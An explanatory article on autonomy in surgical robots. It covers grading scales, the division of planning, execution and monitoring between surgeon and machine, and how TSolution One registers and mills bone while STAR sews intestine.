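# Autonomy in surgical robots, from surgeon-held tools to robots that mill bone and sew intestine

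## What does a surgical robot do, and why is bone easier for it than intestine?

A surgical robot is a powered machine that holds, guides or moves instruments during an operation. Surgeons first used one in 1985, for brain biopsies. Robotic operations rose from 1.8% to 15.1% of general surgery between 2012 and 2018 in a study cited by Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*.

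Surgical robots differ mainly in how much of the work they do. Some only reproduce the movements of a surgeon's hands. Others cut bone or place stitches by themselves while a surgeon watches. These include TSolution One, a commercial robot that mills bone for joint replacements, and STAR, a research robot that sews intestine. No robot yet performs whole operations without a human. Yang and colleagues note that commercial systems rank low on the scales researchers use to grade autonomy.

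### Who moves the instrument

In teleoperation, the surgeon moves hand controls and the robot only reproduces those movements. The best-known example is da Vinci, released in 2000 by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a camera view from inside the patient, and steers instruments on robotic arms at the operating table. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, call this "transparent" teleoperation, in which the instruments replicate the surgeon's movements exactly and the machine makes no decisions. Most of what hospitals call robotic surgery is of this kind, according to the 2026 article *Surgery 4.0*.

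Orthopaedic (bone and joint) surgeons sort their robots into passive, semi-active and active types. The 2025 review *Advancements in Robotic Orthopaedic Surgery* gives examples of each. A passive robot holds or guides while the surgeon cuts. Apollo, a passive knee system from the British company Corin, supplies adjustable cutting guides and live measurements. With a semi-active robot, the surgeon moves the cutting tool, but the robot limits where it can go. Mako, from the American company Stryker, is the usual example. The surgeon pushes a tool mounted on a robotic arm, and the arm resists when the tool reaches the edge of the bone marked for removal in the surgical plan. An active robot moves the cutting tool itself. Examples are TSolution One, from Think Surgical in California, and its predecessor, ROBODOC.

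*A historical journey through total knee arthroplasty*, a 2026 history, reports that semi-active robots are currently the most widely adopted of these types in knee surgery. The line between passive and semi-active is not sharp, though. ROSA, a knee robot from Zimmer Biomet, positions a cutting block against the bone, and the surgeon then cuts along the block with a conventional saw. *Accuracy and Outcomes of a Novel Cut-Block Positioning Robotic-Arm Assisted System*, a review of studies of ROSA, classes it as semi-active, even though it sounds passive. The definition in *Robotic-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Capitanu, Dragosloveanu and colleagues, 2026) would do the same, because it includes robots that place cutting guides with high precision. Active robots are easier to identify because nobody's hand is on the cutter.

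### Automation and autonomy

A robot that moves a cutter by itself makes no choices if every movement comes from a programme that a person approved beforehand. Attanasio and colleagues use this point to distinguish automatic from autonomous behaviour. An automatic system is completely predictable. It can adjust slightly to outside conditions but fails when they vary too much. An autonomous system can cope with a large change because it can replan its task.

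*The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* (Gumbs, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) sets a lower threshold for autonomy. It compares two powered staplers, which close bowel with rows of staples. The Echelon fires when the surgeon activates it. The Signia measures the thickness of the tissue between its jaws and will not fire if the tissue is too thick or too thin. The paper counts the Signia as autonomous because it interprets sensor data before it acts. By the stricter test, the Signia would probably still be automatic, because it can stop but cannot work out another way to close the bowel.

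So a paper with "autonomous" in its title may describe either sort of machine. It is clearer to use *automation* for repeating a fixed programme and *autonomy* for choosing actions from what the machine senses. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a review of machines that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for sale, describes preprogrammed surgical actions as predictable and as a way to reduce variation between procedures. A surgeon can inspect a fixed cutting path before the first cut, but not a path that software will compute during the operation, so a machine that can adapt is somewhat less predictable.

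### Sensing, planning, acting, checking

Roboticists usually describe a surgical robot's work as a cycle of sensing, planning, acting and checking. The robot gets measurements from scans, cameras, position trackers or force sensors and uses them to plan a cutting path or a row of stitch positions. It moves the tool, then measures again and compares the result with the plan. Engineers call this a closed loop because the comparison feeds into the next round. Without the check, the loop is open, and the robot keeps following its plan even if the plan has become wrong.

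All the robot types fit this scheme, but they differ in who performs each step. In teleoperation the surgeon looks, decides and checks, and the robot contributes only the motion. The surgeon also closes the loop when the robot only guides or restrains the hand, as Attanasio and colleagues point out. The 2025 review *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* explains that with an active orthopaedic robot, most of the sensing and planning happens before cutting starts. The robot then makes the cuts, while the surgeon does much of the checking and can halt the machine with an emergency stop. STAR takes over part of the checking. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) describe how the robot takes new images after every stitch. If the tissue has shifted by more than 3 mm from the plan, the software prompts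 the operator to start and approve a new plan.

Surgical robots differ in how much they can sense. Even a robot that follows a fixed path normally has sensors in its joints, and its motors correct the arm when it strays, but those sensors don't measure anything about the patient. Other robots can detect a problem but can respond only by stopping. *Advancements in Robotic Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that in knee replacement with an arm-mounted saw, the procedure stops if vibration from the cutting moves the knee off the planned line. The robot doesn't make a new plan, but stopping works well enough if a surgeon is there to correct the problem and the tissue doesn't change in the meantime.

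### Replacing a joint

Surgeons call the replacement of a joint *arthroplasty*. In a total knee replacement, the surgeon removes the worn end of the thigh bone and the worn top of the shin bone, then covers the cut surfaces with metal and plastic parts. The angles of the cuts determine the alignment of the whole leg. The most common approach is to make each cut perpendicular to the bone's mechanical axis, the straight line along which it carries load, so that the leg ends up neutral. But only a minority of people naturally have neutral legs, and some surgeons now try to reproduce each patient's own alignment instead. According to Capitanu and colleagues, matching the patient's alignment targets more closely may reduce abnormal contact pressure and instability, and help the parts glide along their proper track. Between 20% and 25% of patients are dissatisfied after a conventional knee replacement.

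In a hip replacement, the surgeon removes the ball at the top of the thigh bone and grinds the socket to fit an artificial cup. The surgeon also hollows out the shaft of the thigh bone to hold a stem, which carries the new ball. The joint dislocates more easily if the cup is badly placed, and a badly placed stem can leave one leg longer than the other or cause a limp.

All of this is geometry, which robots are good at. Capitanu and colleagues report that robotic knee replacement placed parts more accurately, as measured on X-ray, in recent randomised trials. But the added accuracy has not consistently produced differences in pain, function or range of movement that patients would notice.

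### Joining intestine

When a surgeon cuts out a diseased length of bowel, the two remaining ends have to be joined. The join is called an *anastomosis*, and surgeons in the United States make well over a million a year. A good one doesn't leak, lets the contents pass through, and has enough blood flow at its edges to heal.

Whether sewn intestine holds and heals depends partly on the spacing, depth and tension of the stitches. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021), a preprint on STAR, defines the two distances that matter most. Suture spacing is the shortest distance between two consecutive stitches, and bite depth is the perpendicular distance from a stitch to the edge of the tissue. The team aimed for 3 mm in both. If the spacing is too wide, fluid can escape between stitches, and if the bite is too shallow, the thread may tear out.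 Tension matters too, because a loose thread lets the edges separate and an overtight one can restrict their blood supply.

A leak is a hole in the bowel wall at the join that lets the bowel's contents escape. *Towards safer colorectal surgery worldwide* (Negoi, van Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) audited 3,521 patients who had part of the colon or rectum removed, at 216 hospitals in 53 countries, and found a leak rate of 7.96% within 30 days. *Clinical Burden of Anastomotic Leak After Elective Colorectal Cancer Surgery* (Cwaliński, Kaczor and colleagues, 2026) examined the consequences of leaks at five Polish centres. Of 943 patients with a join, 55 (5.8%) had a leak. Of those 55, 76.4% needed another operation and 10.9% died within 30 days.

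These figures show why leaks matter, but they are a poor benchmark for a sewing robot. Surgeons in the Polish study stapled 89.7% of the joins and sewed only about a tenth entirely by hand. Both studies also concern the large bowel, whereas STAR has operated on the small bowel of pigs. And much of the risk comes from factors other than stitching. Leaks were about twice as common after rectal cancer surgery as after colon cancer surgery in Poland (8.8% against 4.5%), and in the international audit they were more common after emergency operations than after others (11.4% against 7.1%). Poor blood supply and contamination also contribute to leaks, and even perfect stitching would not remove these causes.

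### Why bone can be planned in advance

Bone has the same shape on the operating table as it had in the scanner. To carry a plan from the scan to the patient, software only has to find out how the bone now lies, a step called *registration*. If *x* is the position of a point in the scan and *y* the position of the same point on the table, then

*y* = *Rx* + *t*

where *R* is a rotation and *t* a shift. The important thing is that one *R* and one *t* serve for every point of the bone. Three angles and three distances fix them completely. In principle three known points on the bone are enough to work them out, provided they do not lie in a line, and further points help to average out errors of measurement. After that, every cut in the plan has a definite place in the room, for as long as the bone stays still or the system tracks its movement.

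A single rotation and shift can't describe how intestine moves, because each point moves by a different amount, and that amount changes from moment to moment. Breathing moves the bowel, and so does peristalsis, the bowel's own squeezing motion. Each stitch also changes the bowel's shape by pulling on the tissue where the next one has to go. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, adds that anatomy varies between patients and that different organs can have similar textures, which makes them hard for software to tell apart.

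In the STAR experiments, Saeidi and colleagues imitated breathing by mounting artificial bowel on a stage that moved 14 times a minute with an amplitude of 3 mm. The planned gap between stitches was also 3 mm, so a needle aimed at where the tissue had been a second or two earlier could miss by a whole stitch. They therefore consider planning before the operation, as practised on rigid tissue, unworkable for soft tissue in such variable surroundings. Attanasio and colleagues also treat soft-tissue planning as an open problem, because the tissue is hard to model and registration to earlier scans is less reliable.

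Keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery makes intestine even harder for a robot to operate on. In open surgery, a team can lift the bowel out of the body and clamp it in a frame. In keyhole surgery, the bowel hangs inside the abdomen on temporary threads, the instruments pivot at fixed entry points and bend slightly under load, and the camera shows less.

Tissue is easier for a robot to work on when it moves less, and some soft tissue moves very little. The skull holds the brain in place, which helps CyberKnife, a robot that aims beams of radiation at tumours without touching the tissue. Blood vessels are also soft, but they confine a catheter to a route that doctors can image precisely, and the catheter needs little more than pushing, pulling and twisting. Yang and colleagues therefore consider surgery inside the vessels to be close to automation. Bone surgery can be harder than it seems because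 ligaments and tendons surround the joint, and the earliest active robots could not distinguish them from bone, according to the British Orthopaedic Association's *Robotic surgery in orthopaedics*. Even with an exact plan for the bone, the cutter may meet tissue that the plan doesn't include.

### Phantoms, removed tissue and living patients

Researchers test surgical robots in three ways. *Phantom* tests use a synthetic model, such as a length of artificial bowel. *Ex vivo* tests use tissue removed from an animal or person. *In vivo* tests take place on a living animal or person, so the term alone does not show whether a study used a pig or a patient. Authors also use the labels loosely. For example, the STAR preprint called its tests on artificial bowel "ex vivo", which the published paper changed to "phantom".

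A method that works on one material may not work as well on another. STAR has to detect when the bowel pauses between breaths, and Saeidi and colleagues compared several ways to do this. Their neural network was right about 92% of the time on phantoms and 90% on images from live pigs. The accuracy of a simpler method, based on changes between camera frames, fell from about 76% to 58%.

Operating on living tissue is a harder test, but it doesn't replace the other tests. On a phantom, researchers can disturb the robot and the surgeons it is compared with in the same way, then measure every stitch. Observing a pig for a week after surgery shows whether the join heals, but by then healing has made several of those measurements impossible.

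## How is a robot's autonomy graded, and where do today's robots fall?

Researchers usually grade a surgical robot's autonomy from 0 to 5. A robot at level 0 only follows the surgeon's commands, and one at level 5 could operate without a human. The idea comes from self-driving cars. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, noted that cars had defined levels of automation while medical robots had none, and proposed six levels to start a discussion.

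Later authors kept the numbers but changed some of the definitions. *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023), a review of robots that work inside vessels and other body passages, bases the levels more on how much of the procedure the robot completes.

| Level | 2017 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy: the robot follows the user's commands, as in teleoperation | The clinician has exclusive control |
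| 1 | Robot assistance: the robot guides or supports a movement, and the human keeps continuous control | The robot assists the clinician |
| 2 | Task autonomy: the robot carries out a specific task that a human starts | The robot carries out a subtask by itself |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy: the robot generates strategies for a task, and a human selects or approves one | The robot carries out longer segments and makes low-level decisions |
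| 4 | High autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot carries out the complete procedure from a plan that a human has approved |
| 5 | Full autonomy: the robot performs an entire operation without a human | The robot performs the entire procedure better than a human and needs no approval |

Levels 1 and 2 differ in how the surgeon controls the robot. At level 1 the surgeon controls it continuously, as with Mako, whose tool the surgeon moves throughout. At level 2 the surgeon gives an instruction, such as where to place a row of stitches, then watches the robot carry it out and steps in if necessary.

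The two versions define levels 3 and 4 differently. In the 2017 version, these levels depend on who makes the decisions. A level 3 robot works out how to do a task and a human approves its strategy, while a level 4 robot makes medical decisions, much as a trainee surgeon does under a senior one. In the later version, the levels depend more on how much work the robot does. A robot that carried out an entire simple operation from an approved plan would reach level 4 even if it made no medical decisions, but it might only reach level 2 under the 2017 definitions.

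Yang and colleagues considered a level 5 robotic surgeon science fiction, but they thought that some devices had already reached level 3 by 2017.

*Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) has a simpler, four-step scale: direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Supervised autonomy covers robots that carry out a task while a surgeon watches, including those whose plan the surgeon adjusts beforehand. TSolution One and STAR would both belong in this category, which avoids the question of whether they are at level 2, 3 or 4, but it is so broad that it gives little information about how the two robots differ.

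### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, has a more detailed scheme. Its technical report *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), also known as IEC/TR 60601-4-1, advises manufacturers but sets no requirements. The report treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It recommends using the word "autonomous" carefully, because in its terminology the word means full autonomy. It also notes that many machines with some autonomy are not robots. One of its worked examples is the automated external defibrillator, which delivers a shock to restore a normal heartbeat.

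The scheme splits a task into four functions: *generating* options, *selecting* one, *executing* it and *monitoring* what happens. A human, a machine or both together can perform each function. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, explain that their version of the 0-to-5 scale simplifies this scheme.

For the three robots introduced earlier, the functions divide roughly as follows.

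| Function | da Vinci | TSolution One | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Surgeon | Planning software and surgeon, before the operation | Robot, during the operation |
| Select | Surgeon | Surgeon approves the plan | Operator approves the plan |
| Execute | Surgeon, through the instruments | Robot mills the bone | Robot sews the bowel |
| Monitor | Surgeon | Mostly the surgeon | Robot and operator |

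*Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) puts both TSolution One and STAR at level 3. In both cases a human approves the plan and the robot executes it, but the robots differ in two ways that the shared grade doesn't reflect. STAR computes its stitch positions in the operating room, after a surgeon has exposed the edges of the bowel, and shares the monitoring with the operator. TSolution One works from a plan made beforehand and leaves most of the monitoring to the surgeon.

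A six-level scale inevitably loses some detail, because even if each of the four functions belonged entirely to a human or entirely to a machine, there would be 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements. In one system, software might generate and select a cutting path, which a surgeon then follows by hand while watching for errors. In another, a surgeon might draw the path and a robot might execute and monitor it. Machines perform two of the four functions in each case, but the two systems could fail in different ways. The IEC report gives descriptive, binary and weighted grading as example methods and doesn't require a single formula.

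The surgeon and the robot can also share a single function. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) applies the four functions to a proposed assistant for surgery through an endoscope, a camera passed into the body. The surgeon would give an instruction, such as to pull back a flap of tissue. An AI model would then generate the detailed movements, monitor the tissue and tools, and execute the movements within safety limits. The surgeon could override it at any time. The surgeon would select each task, but the model could select some of the smaller movements within limits approved beforehand. The paper grades the proposal at level 2 to 3.

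Grading a whole operation is also difficult. *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* notes that clinicians divide a procedure into phases, steps and individual gestures, and that a robot may have a different level of autonomy in each phase. In a knee replacement with TSolution One, the robot mills the bone, but the surgeon opens the joint beforehand and fits the implant afterwards, so a grade of 3 would describe only the milling. The review therefore favours grading the phases first and then estimating the autonomy of the whole system. The result would still depend on how the grades were combined, since quoting only the highest would make a robot seem more autonomous than it is for most of the operation.

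### The robots on the US market

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases and identified 49 surgical robots. They put 42 of these (86%) at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3 and none higher. Their search ended in December 2023, so the counts leave out any robot cleared since.

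The level 2 robots do quite different things:

- Senhance, a system for keyhole surgery, controls its camera automatically.
- CorPath GRX has a set of automated movements for steering instruments through blood vessels.
- AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water.
- TMINI, a handheld bone tool from the maker of TSolution One, compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand.

Lee and colleagues put three robots higher, at level 3, because these robots could generate a strategy for the individual patient as well as carry it out. The three are TSolution One; Mona Lisa 2.0, a prostate biopsy robot; and ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants.

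The FDA first cleared two of the level 3 robots in 2011 and TSolution One in 2015. No other robot reached level 3 between then and the end of the search, although 34 of the 49 robots were new since 2015. Level 2 robots became gradually more common from 2017. Most of the growth in surgical robots was therefore in machines with little autonomy.

The FDA's terminology does not make these distinctions. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that the surgeon has direct and continuous control and the robot has no autonomy. That description fits the 42 robots at level 1 but not an active robot such as TSolution One.

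### Autonomy without machine learning

Robots can act autonomously without machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Lee and colleagues list TSolution One and Mona Lisa 2.0 as having no machine learning in either their FDA documents or their marketing. Once software has computed a path through a rigid bone and registered it to the patient, ordinary motor control is enough to move the cutter along it.

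A robot can also use machine learning without having much autonomy. Lee and colleagues found five robots with machine-learning features, two according to FDA records and three only according to the manufacturers' marketing. ARTAS iX was at level 3, Senhance was at level 2 and the other three were at level 1. In the two robots whose features appeared in FDA records, the learned software did modest jobs, such as helping with registration, moving the camera and making 3D measurements.

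A robot's level therefore does not show whether its behaviour was programmed or learned from data. Wang and colleagues' proposed assistant depends on a learned model for almost everything it does, but its grade overlaps with TSolution One's. The difference between programmed and learned behaviour matters for testing because engineers can inspect a rule directly but usually have to judge a learned model by how it performs on examples.

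### Why graders disagree

Graders disagree even about robots that only copy the surgeon's hand movements. The 2017 scale puts teleoperation at level 0. Attanasio and colleagues put most commercial platforms there too, though not entirely consistently, because they also use two commercial robots, Mako and ROSA, to illustrate level 1. The scale that Lee and colleagues use starts at level 1, so a robot under the surgeon's continuous control can't be graded lower. *Surgery 4.0* also puts teleoperation at level 1. The disagreement is mostly about numbering, since everyone accepts that the surgeon is in charge.

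Other disagreements are harder to explain. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues grade da Vinci at level 0 for general surgery, which the FDA approved it for in 2000, but at level 2 for its first use to remove tumours from the base of the tongue, in 2005. A new kind of operation doesn't make a robot more autonomous if the surgeon still steers every movement, so the higher grade looks like a mistake.

STAR's grade depends on who plans the stitches. Yang and colleagues used a 2016 study of STAR as their example of level 2, describing a surgeon who indicates where the stitches should go and a robot that places them. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues applied the same scale to STAR's work from that year and graded it level 3, describing a robot that makes the plan and a human who only approves it. Each grade is correct for the robot described, so the disagreement is about what STAR did.

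Bone milling has the widest range of grades. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues graded ROBODOC at level 0 for its first hip operations in 1992 and at level 2 for knee replacement in 2000. They graded its successor, TSolution One, at level 3, as did Lee and colleagues. *Surgery 4.0* grades active bone milling at level 4.

The last two grades differ because Lee and colleagues focus on who generates the plan, while *Surgery 4.0* focuses on who executes it. Lee and colleagues give TSolution One level 3 because its software produces a plan for each patient. *Surgery 4.0* gives it level 4 because a machine removes the tissue once the surgeon has validated the plan and registered the bone. The article also gives laser eye surgery level 4, since the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser carries out a programmed sequence. It describes pacemakers as level 5 "in all but name" because they sense, decide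 and act for years without a clinician.

Level 4 is hard to justify for bone milling under either version of the scale. In the 2017 version, a level 4 robot makes medical decisions, which a robot following a validated cutting path does not do. The later version fits a little better, because its level 4 robots work from a plan that a human has approved. But they must also complete the whole procedure, and milling is only part of a joint replacement.

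It is less clear whether TSolution One belongs at level 3. If the planning software designs the operation and the surgeon just approves it, level 3 is right. If the surgeon chooses the implant and its position, and the software only turns those choices into a cutting path, level 2 fits better. AquaBeam also removes tissue according to a map completed beforehand, yet Lee and colleagues put it at level 2.

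Two other details support the lower grade for TSolution One. Yang and colleagues expected a level 3 robot to manage without close oversight, but a surgeon using TSolution One watches the cutter and the screen. Attanasio and colleagues define a level 2 robot as unable to alter its task plan while working, whereas a level 3 robot can make local adjustments. By that test TSolution One is probably at level 2, while STAR comes closer to level 3 because it can propose a new plan partway through.

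### Does a higher level mean more risk?

Lee and colleagues argue that a level 3 robot is not necessarily riskier than a level 1 robot, because risk ultimately depends on the procedure. When Yang and colleagues proposed the scale, they similarly noted that level 3 can have very different implications for a surgical robot and for one that helps someone at home.

A robot's level of autonomy doesn't measure how much harm a mistake could do. ARTAS iX and TSolution One share a level, but a badly harvested hair follicle is a much smaller problem than a thigh bone cut at the wrong angle. Da Vinci has less autonomy than either, yet surgeons use it for major operations on internal organs, where a slip can cause serious bleeding.

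Engineers usually define risk by combining the likelihood and severity of a harm. A robot's level of autonomy doesn't indicate how severe a harm would be, but it may make harm more or less likely. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of harmful malfunctions to rise as robots take over more perception and decisions with less human oversight. The IEC lists possible benefits of autonomy, including faster reactions, more consistent procedures and lower overall risk, but it also warns that automation has been a major contributor to fatal accidents in aviation, where engineers often added it as a safety measure.

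These views are compatible. A robot could introduce new malfunctions and still make an operation safer if it prevented more harm from human error than it caused. Finding out would require comparing outcomes for the same procedure with and without the robot, not just knowing its level of autonomy.

Nagy and Haidegger try to supply some of the missing context with two more scales, each from 1 to 5. The first grades the surgical environment. Bone, with little or no soft tissue involved, scores 3, and living tissue with all its natural movements scores 5. The second grades the task. Suturing scores 4 because it requires understanding the scene, and stopping acute bleeding scores 5 because it also requires anatomical knowledge and the ability to anticipate what happens next. On these scales, sewing a live pig's bowel would rank as harder than milling bone even if both robots had the same level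 of autonomy.

Difficulty isn't the same as risk either. Closing a cut in the skin and repairing an artery both involve suturing, but a failed stitch matters far more in the artery. The IEC report therefore advises manufacturers to define what the device is for and who will use it, and then to examine how its autonomy affects the hazards of that use, rather than inferring risk from the degree of autonomy.

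## How does TSolution One cut bone by itself?

TSolution One consists of TPLAN, a computer workstation on which the surgeon plans the operation, and TCAT, the robot that mills the bone. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019), TCAT has a motorised arm, a base that holds its computer and electronics, a display, and a handheld control with a latching stop button. The FDA had already cleared the robot for hip replacement, and cleared it for knee replacement in October 2019.

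The robot decides very little during the operation, because the surgeon and the planning software have settled the cuts beforehand.

### Planning the cuts

A knee replacement with TSolution One starts with a CT scan of the leg. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps surgeons in Singapore took next. They loaded the scan, with slices less than 3 mm thick, into TPLAN, which displays a 3D model of the thigh bone and shin bone. The surgeon then picked an implant from a library and placed it on the model, which took about 15 to 20 minutes.

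The Singapore surgeons aimed for a straight leg, with the hip, knee and ankle in line. They followed the implant manufacturer's guide for the backward slope of the shin bone cut, and they rotated the thigh part of the implant until it was parallel to a line through the bony bumps on either side of the knee. Surgeons make all these decisions, and the software provides the model and the implant library. By 2021 the library covered eight implant systems from several manufacturers (Innolitics, *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, 2021).

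The plan then goes to TCAT with what the FDA summaries call a "predetermined control file", which directs the arm. The surgeon decides where the implant will go, and the file determines the cutter's path. This supports grading the robot at level 2 rather than level 3.

### Fixing the leg to the robot

In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee from the front and turns the kneecap aside. A foot holder and a thigh support hold the leg. The surgeon puts one pin across the lower end of the thigh bone and another across the upper end of the shin bone. After checking that the arm can reach everything it has to cut, the team connects the pins to a frame on TCAT, which locks the leg to the robot.

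Liow and colleagues report that an employee of Think Surgical also has to be present to control the robot and deal with technical problems. Workspace errors, which occur when the system calculates that the knee is outside the cutter's range, are common. If the team can't correct the error, the surgeon has to finish with conventional tools. The Singapore team abandoned the robot in 10% of its patients.

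### Finding the bone

The sensors in the robot's joints can't locate the bone, so the surgeon must register it before milling. The surgeon touches the surface of each bone with a digitiser, a probe on a jointed arm that measures the position of the probe's tip. The screen shows where to touch, and the probe is thin enough to reach some points by puncturing the skin. For a knee, the surgeon touches about 36 points on the thigh bone and 35 on the shin bone.

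Earlier systems could use metal pins instead. *Bone motion tracking system*, a patent by Mittelstadt and Cohan that Think Surgical now holds, describes how a surgeon fixes marker pins in the bone before the scan and the robot later touches each one. The match is easy because every pin appears in the scan. TSolution One's method doesn't need these pins, but the calculation is harder because the software must work out which point in the scan corresponds to each point the surgeon touches.

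As before, a rotation *R* and a shift *t* carry a point *x* in the scan to its position *y* on the table. If the surgeon touches *n* points *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, the software looks for the *R* and *t* that minimise

*E* = Σᵢ |*y*ᵢ − (*Rx*ᵢ + *t*)|²

where *x*ᵢ is whichever point of the scanned surface ends up closest to *y*ᵢ. *E* is the sum of the squared distances between the touched points and the surface. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

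The standard way to solve this problem is an algorithm called iterative closest point:

1. Start from a rough alignment, based on a few landmarks that the surgeon has identified.
2. Pair each touched point with the nearest point on the scanned surface.
3. Find the *R* and *t* that fit those pairs best.
4. Move the model accordingly, and repeat from step 2 until *E* stops falling.

Step 3 has an exact solution. The best shift moves the average of the scan points onto the average of the touched points, so *t* = *ȳ* − *Rx̄*, and a standard matrix calculation gives the best *R*. But the pairs in step 2 are guesses, so if the starting alignment is poor, the algorithm can settle on a position that is better than its neighbours but still wrong. The FDA summaries call TSolution One's method "point to surface registration" without naming the algorithm, so Think Surgical's version may differ.

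If the points fit the model too poorly, the robot rejects the registration and the surgeon has to touch some or all of them again. The surgeon is responsible for touching the right places.

### Why a close fit can still put the cut in the wrong place

The usual measure of fit is the root-mean-square distance, √(*E*/*n*), roughly the typical gap between a touched point and the surface. But the patient is affected by the error at the cut, which can be much larger.

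Suppose the software gets the rotation wrong by 1 degree. A point at distance *r* from the axis of rotation moves by about *rθ*, where *θ* is the angle in radians. One degree is about 0.0175 radians, so a point 50 mm from the axis moves by 50 × 0.0175 ≈ 0.9 mm. A point 10 mm from the axis moves by less than 0.2 mm, which would be hard to tell from a slight unsteadiness in the surgeon's hand. If the surgeon touched only points close to the axis, the fit would look excellent while a cut 50 mm away was off by almost a millimetre. Spreading the points widely makes the same error much easier to detect.

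The shape of the bone matters too, because the fit uses only the distance from each point to the nearest part of the surface. If the model slides along a flat surface, those distances don't change. Points on the fairly flat top of the shin bone fix the model's height and tilt but do little to stop it from sliding forwards or backwards, so the surgeon also needs points on the front and sides.

An error that affects every point in the same way can go unnoticed. Cartilage barely shows on a CT scan, so if the probe stopped on 2 mm of it at every point on the end of the thigh bone, the software could shift the whole model by about 2 mm and still report a close fit. An error in the measured length of the cutter would be even harder to notice. It would move every cut without changing the fit, because the surgeon registers the bone with the probe, not the cutter.

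A robot can mill exactly the right shape in the wrong place. The specification for ROBODOC, TSolution One's predecessor, had separate limits for position and shape. *ROBODOC® System* (Jung, 2016) gives these as 1.0 mm for the position of the cut and ±0.4 mm across a cross-section for its shape.

A consistent error of this kind appeared when three surgeons used TSolution One to cut 30 model knees. In *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, Cosendey, Stanovici and colleagues (2021) found no error as large as 3 mm or 3 degrees. But the cuts on the thigh bone were typically 1.6 mm too far up the leg, and the middle half of the results fell within a band only 0.5 mm wide. Random mistakes in touching the bone would have scattered the cuts in both directions. The team didn't establish what caused the offset, but thought the small differences between surgeons probably came from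 how they recorded the points.

Ten cadaver knees showed an offset in the same direction, with a median of 1.2 mm. In *Simultaneous Evaluation of Bone Cut and Implant Placement Accuracy*, Cosendey, Stanovici and colleagues (2024) say the registration points, the robot's calibration and the implants may influence such errors. They advise against simply programming the robot to compensate, because a correction that helps in one situation could do harm in another.

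### What the surgeon can change during milling

Once the registration passes, the surgeon starts the robot, and the arm mills the thigh bone and the shin bone. A constant flow of water cools the bone and washes away debris. In the hip version, the cutter is a burr that spins at 80,000 revolutions per minute and needs 5 to 15 minutes to hollow out the thigh bone, according to Dungy and Netravali, in *Active Robotics Total Hip Arthroplasty*. (Dungy is a paid consultant to Think Surgical, and Netravali is an employee.)

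The surgeon watches the cutter, keeps soft tissue out of its way, removes loose bone and can halt the milling with an override button, but can't modify the plan. Liow and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for a version that can adapt to unexpected events. If the surgeon decides halfway through that a cut should be 2 mm higher, the only options are to let the robot finish the original cut or to stop it and continue by hand.

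Continuing by hand also has risks. In one Singapore patient, the shin part of the implant ended up too far to the outer side after the surgeon abandoned the robot, and the patient needed another operation for this 20 months later.

This limitation doesn't apply to every active robot. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, a 2026 study, describes a robot that mills according to either the original plan or one the surgeon has revised during the operation.

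When TSolution One finishes milling, the surgeon takes over again to balance the ligaments, try out the implant and cement it in place. The cadaver study found that the implant can end up tilted even on an accurate cut, possibly because of the cement's thickness or the way the surgeon seats the implant.

### Limits on force and position

Most of the published detail about the safety checks concerns ROBODOC. TSolution One developed from that robot, but its current limits may be different.

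Jung explains that ROBODOC had a force sensor with two thresholds. At 1.5 kilograms-force (about 15 newtons), the robot stopped moving and switched off the cutter. At 3.0 kilograms-force, it cut the power to both the arm and the cutter. The thresholds were there because a force well above what cutting normally requires probably means something has gone wrong. The software also limited the arm's speed and strength so staff would have time to stop it before it did any damage.

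A separate check confined the tip of the cutter to a *safety volume*, a region based on the shape of the implant with a 3 mm margin. The software didn't derive this region from the cutting-path file, so a corrupted path that led outside it would stop the robot. But the cutting path and the safety volume both come from the plan, so a registration error, meaning a wrong *R* or *t*, would displace them together. The cutter could then remove the wrong bone while staying inside the safety volume.

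ROBODOC also had duplicate position sensors in each joint. The robot compared their readings and could switch off the arm if they disagreed.

### Detecting movement of the bone

Registration is only valid while the bone stays where it was when the surgeon touched it. Pins and clamps reduce movement but don't rule it out, so the surgeon also attaches a bone motion monitor. In the hip version, the monitor pauses the robot immediately if it detects thigh bone movement during milling.

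After a stop, the team has to find the bone again. The surgeon places two small tacks in the bone as recovery markers before milling, and the system later uses them to restore the registration without starting over. Two points don't fix the bone's rotation about the line between them, so the system presumably needs further information. HospiMedica's *Active Robotic System Advances Orthopedic Surgery* describes the same sequence for the knee, in which the robot halts, the surgeon recovers the bone's position, and milling resumes.

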